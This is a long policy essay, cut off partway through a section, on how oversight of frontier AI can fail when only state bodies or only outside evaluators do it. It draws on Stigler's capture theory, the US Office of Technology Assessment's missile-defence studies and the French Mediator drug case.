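# How AI oversight fails when only the state, or only outside researchers, can carry it out

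## What an overseer needs, and what it means for one kind to act alone

Overseeing a technology means examining it from outside the firm that makes it and getting the findings acted on. Aircraft, medicines and company accounts have had overseers for decades, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has had them for only a few years. Some are public bodies, such as the US government's AI testing centre. Others are outside evaluators, which are independent of both the developer and the state. OpenAI and Anthropic have let some of these evaluators examine their models. Industries divide the work between the two kinds in different ways, and occasionally one kind does nearly all of it, in which case nobody else is likely to catch what it misses.

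Developers also test their own models, and they know them best. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why outside scrutiny is still needed. A firm may hide what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. Even an honest firm will overlook things, because people can use a language model in more ways than any one team can try.

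Much of this testing takes the form of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes several sorts. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, that anyone with ordinary use of the model can run and score. In adversarial testing, experts try to make the model do something it should not, such as give instructions for a cyberattack. Other studies measure what people manage to do with the model's help. Black-box evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box evaluators inspect its internal workings, and grey-box work lies in between.

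### The parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is what someone needs to examine a technology and get something done about it. It can be divided into six parts: access, skill, independence, steady funding, freedom to publish, and power to compel a remedy.

An overseer needs more access to a frontier model than a public chatbot account gives. Anderljung and colleagues want evaluators to be able to use the base model beneath the finished product, fine-tune it (train it further), and see information about how the developer built it. They point out that whoever grants access has a "de-facto veto power" over the evaluation. Wider access makes leaks and theft more likely, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, lists the right balance between access and security as still unsettled.

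The skills an overseer needs are hard to gather in one place. A few government bodies hold much of the expertise on biological weapons, while the people who build and study models know most about how they behave. Skill also includes a willingness to look for problems that standard tests miss. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and an examiner who works through a fixed checklist will pass such a car.

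An overseer's independence depends on who picks the examiners, who pays them and who decides what they may ask. Enron's outside auditors failed to report the company's fraud partly because they were too close to its management.

An overseer needs money because the work takes many people. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), the longer version of the paper by Stein and colleagues, reports estimates from eleven people at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profit groups. They thought that if the risks prove critical, expert adversarial testing of a single model could soon take 10 to 100 full-time staff for a month. An organisation cannot hire such a team for each new model and dismiss it afterwards, so its funding must be steady as well as large.

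If a developer can stop evaluators from telling anyone what they found, the other parts are nearly worthless. A milder restriction is a redaction right, an agreement that lets the developer remove non-public information from the evaluator's published report. An overseer also needs the power to compel a remedy, which means making a firm fix, restrict or withdraw a product. The usual lists oddly leave this power out. Anderljung and colleagues do not include it among their six requirements for good scrutiny. Stein and colleagues rate auditors on independence, resources, competence and access, and set enforcement and publication aside for brevity. An overseer could meet all of these criteria and still fail to change what a firm does.

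### Blindness, silence and powerlessness

How oversight fails depends on what the overseer lacks. An overseer without enough access or skill may never find the hazard. One that lacks independence, or is bound by a contract, may find it but stay silent. One without authority may find it and announce it, but the firm can carry on anyway.

Blindness, when an overseer doesn't see a hazard, is easy to confuse with silence, when it sees the hazard but doesn't report it, because neither produces a warning. Usually only internal documents, released years later, can settle which it was. The difference affects the fix, since better tests don't help when an overseer already knows and won't speak. Some blindness is bad luck, but a blind spot is a kind of hazard that an overseer tends to keep missing because of how it is built.

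Overseers also make two kinds of error. A missed hazard is a real danger that the overseer fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of a danger that does not exist. In an invented example, an overseer tests 100 models for the ability to help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and ten of them have it. With a low bar for raising concern, the overseer flags nine of the ten dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, which makes one missed hazard and 18 false alarms. With a high bar on the same test, it flags five dangerous models and two harmless ones, which makes five missed hazards and two false alarms. Moving the bar reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better test, which generally means more access or more skill.

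How much evidence an overseer requires before reporting a hazard depends partly on who suffers when it wrongly accuses a company or misses a hazard. A wrongly accused company will complain immediately, but nobody complains about a hazard that no one has reported. An overseer that needs the company's goodwill therefore has a reason to require more evidence, and one that depends on public attention has a reason to require less.

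### Two regimes, seldom pure

Oversight is state-only when public bodies supply nearly all the capacity to examine a technology from outside the firm, and outsider-only when independent researchers, professional bodies or non-profit groups do.

Oversight by only one kind of overseer is rare. Oversight of cybersecurity at US nuclear power plants is about as close to state-only as it gets in civilian industry, but even there, according to Stein and colleagues, the plants' own staff help collect the evidence and private parties help develop the audits. Governments also hire contractors, and non-profit groups take government grants. It therefore makes sense to classify each case by who supplied most of the outside scrutiny. Nuclear cybersecurity then counts as state-only, since the plants' own staff are not outsiders.

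### Why the state might fail

The best-known reason to distrust a state overseer is capture, in which the overseer comes to serve those it oversees through money, shared careers, dependence or habit. The idea goes back largely to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

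The argument starts from the fact that only the state may lawfully coerce, so it can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself: pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products and fix prices. Political parties need votes and money. A policy that favours one industry is worth a great deal to a few firms and costs each voter very little, so the firms organise to get it and voters do not bother to learn about it. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. He thought it would have lost any direct and informed vote. It follows that lecturing the regulators is useless, and that getting a different commission requires changing the political support behind it.

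Stigler tested this on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back competition from trucking. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. Together, these three factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler also tested the idea on the licensing of occupations, but called those results "not robust".

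That is modest support for a sweeping claim. A later assessment in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and singled out the words "as a rule". Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". His evidence also concerned prices, competition and licences, so it leaves open whether safety inspectors come to favour industry in the same way. The mechanism carries over easily enough, though, because a handful of AI developers care intensely about how a testing body behaves, while most citizens will never hear of it.

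An agency that resists industry can still be influenced by the government of the day, because politicians set its budget, appoint its head and can rewrite its task. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* describes public bodies as likely to be independent because the firms they audit neither choose nor pay them, but lists politicisation, corruption and the hope of a later industry job as exceptions. It also predicts that a public body's mandate will weaken when the public loses interest in the risk.

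The state's greatest advantage is that firms and ministries will show a public body things they would show no one else, especially where national security is involved. But that access comes with secrecy, so the findings may stay within government, where no outsider can check them or notice that no one acted on them.

### Why outsiders might fail

Independent overseers usually need the developer's invitation to get access. If the developer can withdraw it, evaluators have to consider whether any harsh criticism could lose them the next round of access, even if nobody threatens them. Private examiners can also expect to see less than state examiners because they lack public authority.

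Their funding is also less secure. Grants end, donors change their minds, and examiners paid by the firm they are examining have a reason to be lenient so that they are hired again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes evaluations of frontier AI as so costly and so dependent on special access that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can do them rigorously. With so few organisations, the field loses much of the variety that outsiders are supposed to bring.

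Outsiders cannot order anyone to do anything. They can publish, persuade or go to court, but a firm, a customer or the state has to act on what they say.

So one would expect a state overseer to fail more often by not speaking up about problems, and outsiders to fail more often because they can't see problems or lack the power to act on them. This is only a loose expectation. An agency with no legal right of entry depends on invitations as much as a non-profit does, and independent researchers can go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Some apparent differences between public and private overseers may come from who funds them and who controls their access.

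### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers also differ in how they come to look at a problem. The standard terms come from political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, accuse agencies of failing to uphold the law, and seek a remedy.

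*Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021), a handbook for Congress, gives an example of each. Its example of a patrol is the yearly budget hearings, where members question agency heads. Its example of an alarm is the 2014 scandal over veterans who died while waiting for care at government hospitals. Congress learned of it from CNN, other media and the veterans department's own inspector general. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that Congress got more for its effort from alarms, since other people do the watching, and that a legislature that seems to neglect its agencies may be relying on alarms.

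The contrast between patrols and alarms also applies to technology, though both the state and outsiders can use either method. An outside evaluator who tests every new model on a schedule is patrolling, and a drug agency that waits for doctors to report side effects is relying on alarms. A patrol misses whatever lies outside its sample or checklist. An alarm depends on someone who can see the harm, recognise its cause and report it, so it works badly for harms that are slow, thinly spread or hidden inside a company. Alarms are also of little use against a catastrophe, which gives no second chance to respond.

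An alarm also does no good unless somebody responds to it. Stigler's reasoning suggests that well-organised groups will raise the loudest alarms, whether or not their problems are the most serious. Four decades after the original article, Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, still found limited evidence on who raises alarms and which alarms lead Congress to act.

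### Who audits what in nine industries

Stein and colleagues compared how the work is divided in nine auditing regimes. Eight are in the United States, and one, for large online platforms, is in the European Union. They rated each regime low, medium or high on seven factors. Four describe the industry: how uncertain its risks are, how badly they could hurt third parties, how much the public cares, and how far a few large firms dominate the market. The other three describe the audit: how much it costs to verify a firm's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how rare the skills are. The table gives the averages, on a scale from 1 to 3, beside the public body's share in three tasks: setting the audit rules, collecting the evidence and judging it.

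| Case | Average score | Tasks the public body takes part in |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 2.66 | all three |
| Aircraft certification | 2.43 | all three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | all three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | all three |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 1.86 | two of the three |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | setting rules |
| Financial securities | 1.50 | setting rules |
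| Company accounts | 1.43 | setting rules |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | setting rules |
| Advanced AI | 1.70 to 2.86 | unsettled in 2024 |

Public bodies do much of the auditing themselves when an audit is critical and a few firms dominate. When the stakes are lower and there are thousands of products to check, they write the rules and leave private auditors to apply them.

The pattern rests on rough numbers. The paper measures public concern by counting Google News results, which number 43 million for nuclear plant cybersecurity and 50,000 for power grid cybersecurity. The public probably doesn't care 860 times as much about nuclear plants. The concentration figure for aircraft certification is for the air transport industry, meaning airlines, although manufacturers are the ones who need their designs certified. The paper's cut-offs are also, by its own account, somewhat arbitrary.

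Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in AI evaluations that concern critical risks, need grey- or white-box access and turn up sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could handle simple benchmarks, most security audits and checks on how a company manages risk. In a jurisdiction the size of the United States, the public body would need hundreds of auditing staff. That figure is rough because it depends on which agencies are used for comparison. Scaling their staffing to an AI industry worth $25 billion, its estimated US size in 2024, gives fewer than 30 people if the model is accounting and as many as 2,000 if it is nuclear cybersecurity.

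This advice is in some tension with Stigler. A market with few firms makes direct public auditing practical, because few audits are needed. But it also makes capture more likely, because a few large firms can more easily pay for a campaign to win over the state.

The larger limit, which Stein and colleagues state themselves, is that their study "does not measure effectiveness of audit regimes directly" and does not establish cause. They assume that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. They document where governments have chosen to audit, not where public auditing catches more. They also studied audits that the law requires, so the comparison barely covers universities and non-profit groups acting on their own initiative, which would do the work under outsider-only oversight.

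## Technology advice to the US Congress before and after 1995

For about two decades the US Congress had its own office for examining new technologies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. OTA was a public body, but much of what it examined was proposed by another part of the state, the president's departments. In the 1980s OTA studied a plan for missile defence, and so did a campaigning group and a professional society. Because a state body and outsiders studied the same technology, their work allows a comparison that Stein and colleagues could not make with their audit regimes.

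### How the office worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it depended on the executive branch for technical advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett had complained that committees took expert testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's view that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

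A formal study could begin in three ways. A committee chair could ask for one, alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or most of its members. OTA's board could order one, or the director could start one after consulting the board. The process was looser in practice. Warner (1984) reported in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical review for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that any member could get a briefing or a short background paper. OTA's staff also suggested topics to committees, which then "requested" them.

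The board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the OTA director, who had no vote. It approved each full study at the start and again before release. By majority vote it could subpoena witnesses and documents, and the law required executive agencies to give OTA the information it asked for. Few overseers have such strong rights of access. But OTA could not run laboratories, so it relied on other people's experiments.

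A small team of OTA staff ran each study and contracted out large parts of it. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, drawn from science, industry, labour and consumer groups, usually met three times to criticise the work. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might read a draft, but the team decided which criticisms to accept. According to Warner, a full report took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000. OTA finished 15 to 20 of these a year in the early 1980s.

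The reports set out options and their likely consequences but did not recommend any. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later defended this practice, arguing that members often want a trustworthy account of the pros and cons so they can decide for themselves. The practice also made it easier for a board split between two parties to approve the reports. Richard Sclove objected, in a report for the Wilson Center, that it gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because deciding which effects of a technology to study already involves value judgements.

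OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 for most of OTA's last decade, and contractors brought the total to about 200. In all, OTA produced some 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* notes that finished reports went to Congress and the public at the same time. So OTA had good access, skilled people and considerable freedom to publish, but it had no power to compel a remedy and only one source of money.

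### Missile defence in 1984

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon got the nickname "Star Wars". Its hardest task was to destroy Soviet missiles in the boost phase, the three to five minutes when their rockets are still burning. After that, a large missile releases up to ten warheads and also decoys, so the defence has many more objects to sort through. Only a weapon in space, or one that used mirrors in space, could reach a missile that early. The leading candidates were lasers and particle beams, which fire streams of atoms.

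Each satellite would spend most of its orbit too far from the Soviet missile fields to be useful, so the defence would need many of them to keep enough overhead at all times. Each would probably cost $1 billion or more, so the number needed became a central issue.

Two panels appointed by the Pentagon studied the idea first and "soundly endorsed" it, according to Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars*. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group that campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons, reached the opposite conclusion in March 1984. Its panel, which included the Nobel laureate physicist Hans Bethe, worked without classified information. According to excerpts in The New York Review of Books, the panel first assumed that every device would work as well as the laws of physics allow and that the Soviet Union would do nothing in response. Even then, it found, laser stations in low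 orbit would "have to number in the thousands", and launching them would cost more than $70 billion.

That count was badly wrong. The physicist Robert Jastrow, who supported SDI, went through the errors in *Commentary* magazine that December, in an article preserved in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025), a digitised White House file. He gave these figures for the number of satellites:

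| Source of the estimate | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| UCS, first report | 2,400 |
| UCS, later testimony to Congress | 800 |
| UCS, later book | 300 |
| Jastrow, working by hand | 200 |
| OTA's background paper | 160 |
| Livermore weapons laboratory | 90 |

According to Jastrow, the UCS panel first treated all the Soviet missiles as if they stood in one spot, though they were spread along a 5,000-mile arc. Correcting this cut the number of satellites needed from 2,400 to 800. The panel then realised that some satellites would be closer to their targets and could destroy them faster, which cut the number to 300. At $1 billion each, the cost of the satellites fell from $2.4 trillion to $300 billion. The panel had also put the weight of a particle accelerator at 40,000 tons, which is absurd for a satellite. Jastrow's figure was 25 tons. The panel had assumed that a wider beam needed a wider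 accelerator, but the beam can spread after it leaves the machine.

Jastrow got his own satellite figure in a day or two with a map of the northern hemisphere and a sheet of celluloid that he turned about the North Pole to imitate the Earth's rotation, so secrecy did not cause the panel's error. He thought the panel had made honest mistakes and missed them because people check a calculation less carefully when it gives the answer they expect. All the errors he found made missile defence look harder. UCS was not neutral. In 1985 it began a campaign against the programme with an appeal from more than 700 scientists, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985).

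Jastrow's figures also need some caution. The lowest count came from Livermore, a laboratory that was developing weapons for the programme, and it assumed a laser of 20 or 25 megawatts with a mirror 30 feet across, which nobody had built. The correction also did not affect the panel's arguments that cruise missiles would fly under the defence, that cheap countermeasures would weaken it, and that nobody could test the software in a real nuclear war.

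The panel had at least published enough of its reasoning for others to find the mistakes, and its estimate had fallen by seven-eighths by the end of the year. But Jastrow complained that UCS never told the press or Congress how much the corrections helped the case for SDI, and months later the magazine *Science 84* was still printing the old figure of 2,400.

### What classified access added

OTA's first study, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, appeared in April 1984, a month after the UCS report. Ashton Carter, a former OTA employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it with full access to classified information, including briefings at the weapons laboratories. Yet Carter (1984) said that an unclassified account of the subject could be "fully adequate", because the relevant physics was well known and the weapons were still such vague ideas that secret details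 made little difference. He expected secrecy to matter more once engineers were developing actual weapons. If he was right, secrecy handicaps outsiders least when a technology is at its earliest stage.

Carter concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". One of his reasons concerned interceptors based near the sites they defend. In his example, an attacker has ten warheads, and a defender has ten missile silos but needs only one to survive. If the attacker aims one warhead at each silo, the defender can save a randomly chosen silo with one interceptor. If the defender instead has to save all of ten cities, the attacker can send all ten warheads to any one of them, so each city needs ten interceptors, for a total of 100. Doubling the number of warheads would require one more interceptor for the silo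 and 100 more for the cities.

Weapons that struck during the boost phase would avoid this problem, but Carter listed other ways to evade them. The US MX missile burned for three minutes. Studies for the Pentagon had shown that a missile of about the same size could finish burning in less than one minute if it carried a quarter less payload. It would also burn out inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot reach. Carter left open whether an imperfect defence, such as one that protected some missile silos, would be worth having.

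Critics also found errors in Carter's work, which his access to secret information had not prevented. Jastrow wrote that Carter had bunched the satellites together in their orbits and so concluded that the number needed would rise in direct proportion to the number of Soviet missiles. Physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory calculated that it would rise roughly with the square root of the number of missiles. Four times as many missiles would then require only twice as many satellites, so the Soviet Union could not easily win by building more missiles. Jastrow also said that Carter had underestimated the thickness of the lead shield needed to stop a particle beam by a factor of 15, even though a table in the same paper gave the right figure.

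The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent it to three outside reviewers, who praised it and advised against withdrawing it. Warner thought all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. He had a stronger complaint about procedure. The board's review was meant to keep OTA's work balanced, but the board never formally reviewed or approved this paper, OTA's most disputed publication, because it required approval only for full reports. It did not have to approve the $29,700 cost either, because the director could spend up to $30,000 at his own discretion.

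Warner also accused OTA of revealing secrets. An Army official had told Carter that the draft contained sensitive material, and OTA published it without a formal security clearance. A Pentagon inquiry found nobody in the department "deliberately culpable". The FBI would not investigate unless OTA's board or one of the agencies asked it to. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to ask, partly because it would have had to publicly identify the sensitive passages.

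The Pentagon's panels and OTA disagreed, although both had classified access. This may be partly because they were judging different goals, since the administration had never made clear whether it wanted a perfect or a partial shield. UCS and OTA agreed, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because state and outside examiners who share people and data can share mistakes. Carter had co-chaired a UCS forum on space defence, and he thanked Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin in his paper for their help. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, October 1984) drew on the UCS group's work and adapted a table of missile characteristics from Carter's paper.

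The American Physical Society, the professional association of US physicists, also got access to classified material. Its 1987 study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) concluded that finding out whether such weapons could work against missiles would take a decade or more of research. Outsiders could therefore see secret material without joining the government, but only with the government's permission.

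### The chapters that the Pentagon withheld

In a spending law for 1986, Congress told OTA to study whether SDI was feasible and whether it could survive an attack. It asked for classified and unclassified versions of the report. This time OTA appointed a broad advisory panel. Its members included Garwin and people from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories and from weapons contractors such as Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas. The chief scientist of the Pentagon's SDI office attended as an observer.

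The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)'s *SDI* (1988) warned of a significant probability that software problems would make the missile defence fail catastrophically in its first real war, losing at least 90 percent of its performance. Large software systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many repairs, but a missile defence would probably be used only once. SDI officials replied that the problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed other systems without testing them completely. OTA also found that an early version of the defence might destroy anything from a few Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of them, and that nobody in the programme had seriously studied what would happen if both the United States and the Soviet Union had such weapons in space.

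OTA delivered the classified report at the end of August 1987, then spent months trying to agree with the Pentagon on what the public could read. That November, the SDI office helped OTA rewrite the whole report into a version that both considered unclassified. The Pentagon still refused to release the last three chapters, which dealt with how an enemy might fool or attack the defence. That was half of what Congress had asked about. When OTA published the public version in May 1988, it summarised the main conclusions of those chapters in the first chapter and printed only their tables of contents at the back.

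In its preface, OTA wrote that the chapters contained nothing an adversary did not already know, and that the Pentagon's position "stifles rational public debate". Outsiders cannot easily judge the first claim, but the SDI office, which had every reason to protect real secrets about its own programme, had agreed with OTA. The Pentagon was responsible for the programme and had also decided how much of a critical study the public could read. Secrecy over government tests of AI models raises the same problem.

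OTA had found the weaknesses and told Congress about them. The public heard its conclusions too. In June 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1988) that Soviet missiles might knock out an early version of the defence. But readers could not see how OTA had reached that view. Jastrow could correct the UCS satellite count because UCS had published its working, whereas nobody without a security clearance could do the same for OTA's withheld chapters.

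### The 1995 vote

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they started with Congress's own staff. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of Congress's budget, said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had "good, solid professionals" but duplicated other agencies' work. The Congressional Research Service had a science division, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, had its own scientists. Congress could also turn to the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had passed on the same doubts about duplication in 1979.

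Critics also said OTA was too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, recalled that its reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. This objection is hard to dismiss, because studies that take one to two years will miss many votes. OTA tried to make up for the delay with briefings, testimony and interim papers.

The official case for closure relied less on the accusation of bias, but that accusation had a long history. A Republican member of the board resigned in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. After the two missile-defence studies, Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". Senator Ted Stevens had warned as early as March 1984 that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking on such partisan subjects. There is no proof that the dispute over SDI led to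 the closure 11 years later. Even Warner had wanted to reform OTA rather than abolish it. He proposed that the board approve every publication and that OTA print the comments of any agency whose information it used, as GAO already did.

OTA's defenders included Republicans. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service. Representative Henry Hyde supported the proposal, saying it would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million without losing the function. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, the amendment failed, but according to a Senate committee report quoted in that history, the House adopted a transfer of this kind. The Senate committee opposed the transfer because it thought a merger would harm the research service. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, argued for keeping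 OTA as it was. He said GAO employed "auditors and accountants, not scientists" and the other agencies were themselves facing cuts and more work. Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to close down, and it had no funding after February 1996.

OTA's neutrality may have made it harder to save. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Office of Technology Assessment* suggests that because OTA presented itself as a source of objective information and did not press for particular policies, it could say little against the claim that a larger information service could do its job. OTA had avoided recommendations so that it would not offend either party, and as a result neither party had much reason to defend it.

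### Who advised Congress afterwards

Congress still had other sources of advice. According to one analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites, it turned more often to the National Academies, the non-profit bodies that advise the government on science, but soon returned to its earlier level of use. The academies generally bring experts together to agree on a recommendation rather than to lay out the options. Universities and think tanks also produced studies, but Peha thought that academic work rarely arrived when Congress needed it, and that members had to suspect any outside author of a hidden agenda.

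The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that closing OTA made it harder for members to deal with complex issues and "arguably" increased lobbyists' influence. This is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement, and many other things changed in Congress over the same years, including the size of its staff. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) reports that since 1985 Congress had cut the Congressional Research Service by 29 percent, GAO by 41 percent and the staff of House committees by half. Because these figures start a decade before OTA closed, they do not show the effect of the closure, but they suggest that Inouye was right to doubt that other agencies would have people to spare.

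GAO eventually took over part of OTA's work. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO chose to assess fingerprint scanners and similar technology for border control. It consulted 35 outside experts with help from the National Academies and published the assessment in November 2002. From 2002 to 2019 GAO completed 16 technology assessments. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand the team to 140.

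This record is the best evidence on whether OTA duplicated other agencies' work. If other agencies had been doing the same job, assessments should have continued at roughly the old rate after 1995. Instead, GAO took seven years to produce its first one, and over the next 18 years it completed about as many as OTA used to finish in a year. The comparison is imperfect because GAO also did science-related audits and the Congressional Research Service went on writing shorter papers about technology, so members who needed a quick briefing may have lost little. But Congress clearly lost a steady supply of long studies that tried to anticipate a technology's effects.

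It is much harder to say whether Congress made worse laws as a result, because we can't know what it would have done had OTA stayed open. OTA's reports often came too late, so they might not have changed many votes. Several think tanks have nevertheless called for its return. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office*, published by Harvard's Ash Center in 2024, almost 30 years after OTA closed, compares designs for a successor.

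### A weakness of state bodies, or of a single funder?

OTA's end looks more like a case of politicians deciding they no longer wanted an overseer they paid for than of capture by industry, the other danger for public bodies. Its loudest critics were defending a president's weapons programme, although contractors also stood to gain from it, and the politicians who closed OTA cited duplication and cost.

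Dependence on a single funder cannot fully explain OTA's closure, because the Congressional Research Service and GAO also depended on Congress for their money and survived, though with fewer staff. Both were far larger than OTA and had more clients. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's fact sheet *Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA had around 200 staff in 1995, while GAO still had 3,250 employees in 2019 after all its cuts. Any member could put a question to the Congressional Research Service, but OTA's full studies went mainly to committee chairs, and some critics thought it answered to little more than its own board. When Republicans took control of the House after 40 years of Democratic majorities, the new chairs had no history of ordering studies from OTA.

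After the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995, the Pentagon and other executive departments kept their own experts. But the state lost a second public body that could get the same information and disagree with them, as OTA had done over the Strategic Defense Initiative. State oversight can therefore become much weaker even while most of the state's experts keep their jobs.

A non-profit group funded by one donor could close just as suddenly, and without a public debate. OTA's closure is therefore a better argument against small overseers with one funder and few clients than against public bodies in general, though it is only one case. Legal authority did not protect OTA either. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so on paper OTA still has its board, its duties and its right to information. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget included nothing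 for it.

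## Benfluorex: a French state regulator misses a drug's harm

Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a drug regulator can order a company to stop selling a product. The French drug agency had this authority over benfluorex, a pill that the company Servier sold as Mediator from 1976 to 2009. The drug damaged some patients' heart valves, and the agency suspended it ten years after the first clear reports of this harm. Public bodies did nearly all the outside checking of medicines in France, so oversight was close to state-only.

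### How regulators monitor a drug after approval

Companies test a drug on patients before a regulator approves it, but these trials are too small to show rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 2,000. A trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 61 percent chance of producing no cases, and a single case would prove little. If 300,000 people then take the drug, it will harm about 150 of them. Most trials are also too short to reveal damage that builds up over years.

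Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance. It usually starts when a doctor suspects that a drug has made a patient ill and reports the case. Specialists then judge how likely the drug is to have caused the illness by checking whether it began after the patient started the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped, and whether something else could explain it. They also look for patterns, such as one drug appearing unusually often in reports of one illness.

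Relying on doctors' reports is what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire-alarm oversight. Doctors report only some of the harm they see, and they are least likely to suspect a drug when the illness is common anyway. The reports also leave out everyone who took the drug without harm, so regulators can use them to identify a possible risk but not to measure it.

Researchers measure a drug's harm by comparing groups of people. In a case-control study, they start with people who have the illness and similar people who do not, and count how many in each group took the drug. In a cohort study, they start with people who took the drug and people who did not, and count how many in each group fall ill. A case-control study suits rare illnesses, and researchers can do one quickly in a single hospital, while a cohort study of a rare harm needs a very large database.

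In France, regional centres received doctors' reports and entered them in a national database. A technical committee examined the reports and prepared cases for a national pharmacovigilance commission. A separate commission advised on which drugs should be on the market. A warning could stall at any of these stages before reaching the head of the agency.

### A diabetes pill related to appetite suppressants

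After the withdrawal, the French government asked its inspectorate for social affairs (IGAS) to find out what had gone wrong. *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR®* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011) drew on about a hundred interviews and 40 years of files. The investigators had only six weeks and no legal power to inspect Servier.

Servier's researchers identified benfluorex in 1966 while looking for drugs that would suppress appetite like amphetamine but without its side effects. The body turns benfluorex and two other Servier drugs, fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, into norfenfluramine, a strong appetite suppressant. At the recommended doses, all three put about the same amount of norfenfluramine into the blood.

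Servier already sold fenfluramine for weight loss and wanted to enter a more profitable market. It presented benfluorex as a treatment for disorders of fat and sugar metabolism, although it had little evidence for this use. In 1974 the health ministry authorised benfluorex, under the brand name Mediator, as an aid to dieting for people with high blood fats and for overweight diabetics, but many doctors prescribed it for weight loss.

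Fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine turned out to cause pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and deadly rise in pressure in the lung arteries, and to damage heart valves. The agency restricted both drugs in 1995 and suspended them in September 1997, but it left Mediator on sale for another 12 years.

### Thirty years of warnings

According to Prescrire's *Mediator° disaster* (2024), the French medical journal *Pratiques* printed the chemical formulas of benfluorex and fenfluramine in 1977 and asked why Servier had not mentioned how similar they were. Prescrire, an independent journal for doctors and pharmacists, has followed benfluorex since 1986. From 1989, doctors reported pulmonary hypertension in patients on Mediator. These patients had taken other drugs too, and each time the specialists mainly blamed dexfenfluramine.

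In May 1995 the pharmacovigilance system opened an unofficial inquiry into benfluorex, sold as Mediator, because of its chemistry. Over the next ten years the technical committee held 17 meetings before the drug reached the national commission's agenda. Meanwhile, medical advisers at the national health insurer wrote to the agency about the drug's use for slimming, but the agency did not pass their letter to the pharmacovigilance committees.

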